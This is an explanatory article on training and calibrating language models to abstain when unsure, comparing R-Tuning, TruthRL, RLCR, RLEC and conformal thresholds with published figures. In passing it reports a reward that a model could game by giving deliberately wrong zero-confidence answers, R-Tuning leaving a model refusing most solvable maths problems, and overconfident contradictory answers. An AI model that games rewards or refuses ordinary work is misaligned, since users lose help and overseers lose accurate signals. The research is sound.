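"The document doesn't say" can be true when "I don't know" is false. The passage about 404 errors doesn't name a laboratory, but a model may well remember the story about CERN. The most useful reply would say that the passage doesn't name the laboratory and that the model remembers it as CERN, which the user should check. If the system prompt allows answers only from the document, the model should say that the document doesn't name the laboratory, because "I don't know" would be untrue.

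The two statements depend on different abilities, so good calibration in one setting is weak evidence of good calibration in the other. Among the three models with published abstention rates for both settings, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained most without documents but gave the most wrong answers when a document was insufficient. GPT-4o abstained least without documents and gave the fewest wrong answers with an insufficient one. However, the questions differed between the two tests, and three models are too few to establish a pattern. Results also vary between document tests, as the models that Nguyen and colleagues studied answered far more of the unanswerable questions in one document dataset than in the other.

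An operator who sets a confidence threshold on closed-book questions should therefore set it again after adding search. The new test should include questions for which search finds pages on the right subject but without the answer, because a threshold chosen only on questions whose documents contain the answer is likely to be too low for these.

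## Can training make a model's account of its limits reliable?

Training can make a model abstain more often when it would have been wrong, and can bring its stated confidence much closer to its accuracy. Neither improvement carries over fully to unfamiliar questions. In an October 2026 comparison, models trained to abstain chose which questions to decline about as well as outside software did by withholding the least certain answers of models without that training.

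### Learning from "I don't know" labels

The best-known early method is R-Tuning, published in 2024. In the version that An and colleagues describe, it has three steps:

1. The model answers a large set of questions with known answers.
2. Questions it got right keep the correct answer. For questions it got wrong, "I don't know" replaces the answer.
3. The model trains on these replies until it tends to reproduce them.

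A single answer is a noisy test of whether a model knows something, so *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sampled 256 answers to each question and used the label "I don't know" only if all of them were wrong.

The labels also become outdated, because they describe the model before training, and what it can answer changes as training proceeds. Wei and colleagues tried giving their own method, described below, a bonus for abstaining on questions labelled as unknown. The bonus slightly lowered the average net score, which they attribute to the fixed labels.

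R-Tuning can also make a model far too cautious. Llama 3.1 8B solved 83% of school maths problems before R-Tuning on factual questions. Afterwards it solved 2.4% and abstained on 91.3%. The model had apparently learned that "I don't know" is a common reply, without learning when it is true.

### Scoring abstention between right and wrong

TruthRL uses reinforcement learning instead of labels. A right answer scores +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. The model replies to each question several times. Training then makes the replies that score above the average for that question more likely and the others less likely.

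TruthRL scores a right answer +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, and replies that score above the average for their question become more likely. Suppose the model replies twice to a question, abstaining once and answering wrongly once. The average is −0.5, so abstention becomes more likely. If abstentions also scored −1, the two replies would tie and the model would learn nothing from them. Under TruthRL, if the second reply had been right, the average would have been +0.5 and abstention would have become less likely. Training therefore encourages abstention on questions the model keeps failing and discourages it on questions it sometimes gets right. Each round uses new replies, so which questions fall into each group is updated as the model changes.

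Wei and colleagues trained models on one set of factual questions, CRAG, and tested them on that set and three others. The table gives the closed-book averages for Llama 3.1 8B, with risk calculated from the other columns.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 62% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | 63% |
| +1 for right answers, −1 for everything else | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 | 63% |
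| TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 40% |

R-Tuning removed more than a third of the wrong answers, but it removed right answers in about the same proportion. The answers that remained were no more reliable than before, as if the model had abstained at random. TruthRL removed more than half of the wrong answers and hardly any right ones. R-Tuning did better on Qwen2.5 7B, where it reduced risk from 73% to 54%, but that model then answered only 21% of the questions.

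### Rewarding an honest probability

The third approach trains the confidence figure itself. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their method RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, and receives:

reward = outcome − (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which here acts as a penalty.

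Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right and the model reports a confidence of *q*. The penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so on average it is:

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = (q − 0.7)² + 0.21

The model can't avoid the 0.21, because it can't know how this particular answer will turn out. The rest disappears only when *q* is 0.7, the true probability. A penalty equal to the plain gap between confidence and outcome would not have this property:

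| Reported confidence | Average squared penalty | Average plain gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With the plain gap, the model would do best by claiming certainty about every answer that was more likely right than wrong.

With the squared penalty alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero. The point for a right answer removes this incentive. If the model reports the true probability *p* that its answer is right, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which is 0.49 for the answer above and zero for the deliberate mistake. A logarithmic penalty also favours honest probabilities, but it would restore the incentive, because an answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the deliberate mistake.

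Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They supplied eight paragraphs with each question and often left out one or both of the necessary ones. Training that rewarded only correct answers left the model with an expected calibration error of 0.37. RLCR reduced this to 0.03, with nearly the same accuracy (62.1%, against 63.0% with the correctness-only reward). Prompting the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty reduced the error only to 0.34, so the reward mattered much more than the prompt. The test was not closed-book, so the model may have partly learned to check whether the paragraphs contained the answer.

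### Abstention training at equal coverage

TruthRL could reduce risk by making a model choose better when to abstain or by making its answers better. Zhang and colleagues separate these effects by counting wrong answers:

wrong answers left = wrong answers before − net corrections − wrong answers withheld

Net corrections are the wrong answers that training fixed minus the right answers it spoiled. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong before training. After training, it answers 60 and abstains on 40. If training made a net 3 corrections and 32 of the 40 abstentions replaced wrong answers, 5 wrong answers remain (40 − 3 − 32), and the risk is 5 ÷ 60, or 8%. The share of abstentions that replaced wrong answers, 32 of 40 or 80%, measures how well the model chose which questions to abstain on.

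One study used TruthRL to train three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on closed-book questions from TriviaQA, PopQA and Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries. For comparison, the study had each original model answer every question, then withheld its least confident answers until the share of questions answered matched that of the TruthRL version.

TruthRL was better at choosing when to abstain than the two weaker confidence scores compared earlier, average token probability and P(True), but no better than the strongest, semantic entropy, which measures how much ten further answers differ in meaning. The original model would have been wrong 84.3% of the time when TruthRL abstained, while 84.6% of the answers withheld using semantic entropy would have been wrong. Semantic entropy was slightly ahead in six of the nine combinations of model and dataset, and the two methods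 never differed by more than 1.4 percentage points.

TruthRL still had the lower risk, 26.9% against 31.3%, because its answers were more often correct. Its net corrections amounted to 5.1% of the questions it answered. Training to abstain therefore improved the model's answers, but did not make it better than a good outside score at deciding which ones to withhold.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers could handle accuracy and abstention separately. They trained the same models only for accuracy, then fitted a probe to predict which answers were right and withheld answers with low scores. The table shows average risk, and all methods within each row answer the same share of questions. UCPO is a newer method that adjusts the reward for abstaining during training.

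| Abstention training | Its own risk | Original model with a probe | Accuracy training, then a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a probe on a model with no further training. The results for TruthRL were much closer. Training for accuracy and then selecting with a probe had 1.5 points lower risk on average than three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, and this method did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. Its average advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, where the method's risk was 5.05 points lower than TruthRL's. On the other two models, it was 0.3 points higher. With semantic entropy in place of the probe, the average advantage fell to 0.17 points.

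The stronger argument for separating the jobs is that an operator can move the outside threshold at any time. But the probe needs answers labelled right or wrong, and developers have to refit it after accuracy training, which often damaged Llama's own confidence signals. Semantic entropy needs no labels but requires ten extra answers per question. A model that abstains by itself needs neither a probe nor extra answers. In the comparison, each probe and each abstention-trained model had the advantage of being tested on questions from the dataset it was trained on.

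### Caution that developers cannot adjust

In principle, developers can set a model's caution by changing the reward for abstaining. If a right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention *r*, answering pays when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. Zhang and colleagues trained separate models with different values of *r*. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Reward for abstaining | Should answer above | Coverage, Natural Questions | Coverage, PopQA |
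|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 51.7% | 19.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 50.6% | 19.7% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 47.0% | 23.2% |

Raising the threshold from 25% to 75% hardly changed coverage on Natural Questions, and the model answered slightly more questions on PopQA. Coverage varied by less than five points in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

The change from answering to abstaining was abrupt. When an abstention scored −1, the same as a wrong answer, the model answered almost every question. At −0.9, even a 5% chance of being right should justify an answer, but the share of questions the model answered fell sharply. That share then stayed within a narrow range as the reward for abstaining rose further.

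Zhang and colleagues cite an analysis by Che and colleagues that traces this collapse to the training process itself. If every reply to a question is an abstention, all the replies score the same, so none is above average and training no longer pushes the model to try an answer again. Such training normally also pulls a model back towards its earlier behaviour, but according to the analysis that pull vanishes too.

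The collapse may not be universal. Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for Llama 3.1 8B with documents supplied, and abstention rose from 15% at a reward of −0.5 to 24% at 0 and 34% at +0.5. The documents may explain the difference, because they can give the model more varied levels of certainty than its memory does.

Software can make a collapsed model more cautious by withholding some of its answers, but it can't make the model answer more questions, because the model produced no answers to the ones it declined.

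### Training a model to follow a stated threshold

Putting the threshold in the prompt would be more convenient, but models without special training respond weakly to it. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) had 11 models list the information a question required, rate their confidence in each item, and answer only if the average reached a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 reduced the share of questions answered only from 94.5% to 93.7%. At 0.9 it fell to 87.6%, but just 31% of the abstentions were justified.

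An earlier method by Wu and colleagues trained a model on many thresholds, using the penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer that Kalai and colleagues propose. The model ignored the thresholds. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a simple reason. Training compared each reply's score with the group's average and then divided the difference by the spread of scores in the group. Take eight replies, four wrong and four abstaining:

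| Threshold | Score of a wrong answer | Distance from average | After dividing by the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 90% | −9 | 4.5 | 1 |

The division cancels the penalty, so a mistake counts for no more at 90% than at 50%. The size of the penalty still has some effect in groups that contain all three of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, but such groups were rare.

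He and colleagues removed the division in their own method, RLEC. High thresholds then dominated training because their penalties were large. To prevent this, RLEC multiplies all three scores by the same factor, which shrinks as the threshold rises. This scaling leaves the best decision unchanged. The factor has little effect early in training, while the model learns to tell thresholds apart, and its full effect at the end, when stability matters more. When they applied the full factor from the start, the model never learned to tell thresholds apart.

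The prompt tells the model to answer only if its confidence meets a given threshold. When the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, Qwen3-4B's average abstention rate across eight tests of mathematics, science and factual knowledge rose from about 19% to 49%, and its average accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. TruthRL and the reproduction of the earlier method barely responded to the change in threshold.

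He and colleagues trained with thresholds up to 0.90, in steps of 0.01, and then tested thresholds up to 0.95. Abstention and accuracy continued their trends without a jump. This is encouraging, but the new thresholds are just beyond the trained range, and the test used only competition mathematics. Training and testing also used only one wording of the instruction, and, as described earlier, a request for short replies was enough to remove the caution that Moon had trained into OLMo 3.

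Results were weakest on closed-book factual questions. Qwen3-30B, the larger model in the study, answered 8.3% of SimpleQA Verified questions correctly when it had to answer all of them. The published shortfalls imply that when it could abstain, only about 9% of its answers were right on average, although the thresholds went up to 90%. It declined many questions, but chose them little better than at random. It did somewhat better on AA-Omniscience, where its accuracy rose from 20% to roughly 30% at the higher thresholds.

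RLEC therefore gives an operator control without making the model much better at recognising its errors. For comparison, He and colleagues trained the model with RLCR and withheld answers when its stated confidence was below a cut-off. At equal coverage, the two methods had about the same risk. But RLCR's confidence figures all had one decimal place, so the cut-off allowed only coarser adjustments than RLEC.

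### What a conformal guarantee covers

*Conformal abstention* uses labelled questions to set an outside threshold and provides a statistical guarantee. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that works with free-form answers and needs no retraining.

Suppose an operator has 999 questions with known answers and wants the model to answer 60% of future questions. The model answers all 999, and the operator assigns each answer an uncertainty score, for example from its token probabilities. The operator sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the 600th as the threshold. After that, the system gives an answer only if its score is at or below the threshold.

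If the next question comes from the same source as the 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order, so it has a 60% chance of falling within the first 600. This holds however poor the uncertainty score is, because the guarantee covers only how often a score falls in that range, not whether the answer is true.

A second guarantee covers correctness. Suppose that 499 of the 999 answers were right and that 450 of those are below the threshold. Xu and colleagues combine three quantities:

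share of answers that are right ≥ share of right answers kept × overall accuracy ÷ coverage

With small corrections for sample size, this is 0.9 × 0.4995 ÷ 0.601, or about 75%. That is close to the share of right answers among those that passed, which was 450 out of 600. The calculation treats accuracy in the sample as the model's true accuracy, so this guarantee is less exact than the first when there are few labelled questions.

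Neither guarantee applies to a single answer or a single subject. A rate of 75% could combine 95% on popular subjects with 35% on obscure ones. The guarantees also assume that new questions are *exchangeable* with the labelled ones, meaning that nothing about the new questions as a group sets them apart. Here is what happens in an invented example if users start asking mainly about obscure subjects while the model and threshold stay the same:

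| Per 1,000 questions | Answered | Right | Share of answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 popular, 500 obscure | 400 + 200 | 380 + 70 | 75% |
| 100 popular, 900 obscure | 80 + 360 | 76 + 126 | 46% |

Coverage also drops from 60% to 44%, so both guarantees fail. Moon's outside threshold had the same problem when the correction came from TriviaQA and the questions came from PopQA.

The method also can't make a weak score stronger. Xu and colleagues improved their score by measuring how much the layers that store facts contributed to each answer. Across six datasets, an average of only 75% of the answers given were right, though this was better than with the other scores they tried.

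### Does the training carry over to new subjects?

Training a model to assess its own knowledge carries over partly to new question sets, and training with "I don't know" labels seems to carry over worst. An and colleagues trained two models on TriviaQA and tested them on three other sets. The score in the table runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a model answers questions it could answer before training and abstains on those it couldn't. The last method in each group uses only the quarter of the training questions that a probe most easily classifies as known or unknown.

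| | TriviaQA (trained) | Natural Questions | SciQ (science) | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, abstention instruction only | 49 | 59 | 10 | 24 |
| Llama 3 8B, R-Tuning | 74 | 59 | 64 | 25 |
| Llama 3 8B, clearest quarter | 77 | 64 | 68 | 31 |
| Qwen3-8B, abstention instruction only | 63 | 60 | 58 | 20 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Tuning | 75 | 59 | 59 | 21 |
| Qwen3-8B, clearest quarter | 78 | 62 | 60 | 22 |

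R-Tuning did far better than an instruction on the questions it was trained for. On the new sets its advantage almost disappeared, except for Llama on science questions, where the instruction alone produced hardly any useful abstentions. Removing the doubtful training questions helped, but usually by only a few points. The models knew so few of the SimpleQA answers that a handful of mistakes lowered their scores a lot, so the low scores there don't by themselves show that the training failed to carry over.

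TruthRL fared better. Llama 3.1 8B trained only on CRAG, but its closed-book risk fell on every set:

| | Coverage, before → after | Risk, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CRAG (trained) | 85% → 55% | 53% → 30% |
| Natural Questions | 93% → 75% | 53% → 41% |
| HotpotQA | 88% → 52% | 61% → 36% |
| MuSiQue | 75% → 24% | 86% → 66% |

The model also kept its ability in mathematics, solving 84.6% of the school problems and abstaining on 2.7%. But two-thirds of its answers on MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, were still wrong. Because the model also answered a smaller share of questions, we can't tell from these figures how well it chose which unfamiliar questions to answer, compared with using an outside score. Zhang and colleagues don't settle this either, because they trained and tested on the same datasets.

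Damani and colleagues tested the stated confidence of the model trained on HotpotQA on six other datasets, including TriviaQA, SimpleQA, mathematics and graduate-level science. Its average calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.40 for the base model and 0.46 after ordinary reinforcement learning. Its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.54 and 0.50. Despite this improvement, its calibration error was seven times higher than on HotpotQA, and Damani and colleagues describe errors on new subjects as often high. A version trained on mathematics had a calibration error of 0.25 on other subjects.

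One reason may be that the model learns to use signs of missing knowledge that differ from one subject to another.

An operator can sometimes detect the problem without knowing any right answers. When a question has only one right answer, a model's confidence in the different answers it gives should add up to no more than 100%. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and added up the model's confidence in each distinct answer. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar datasets, where the model gave high confidence to contradictory answers.
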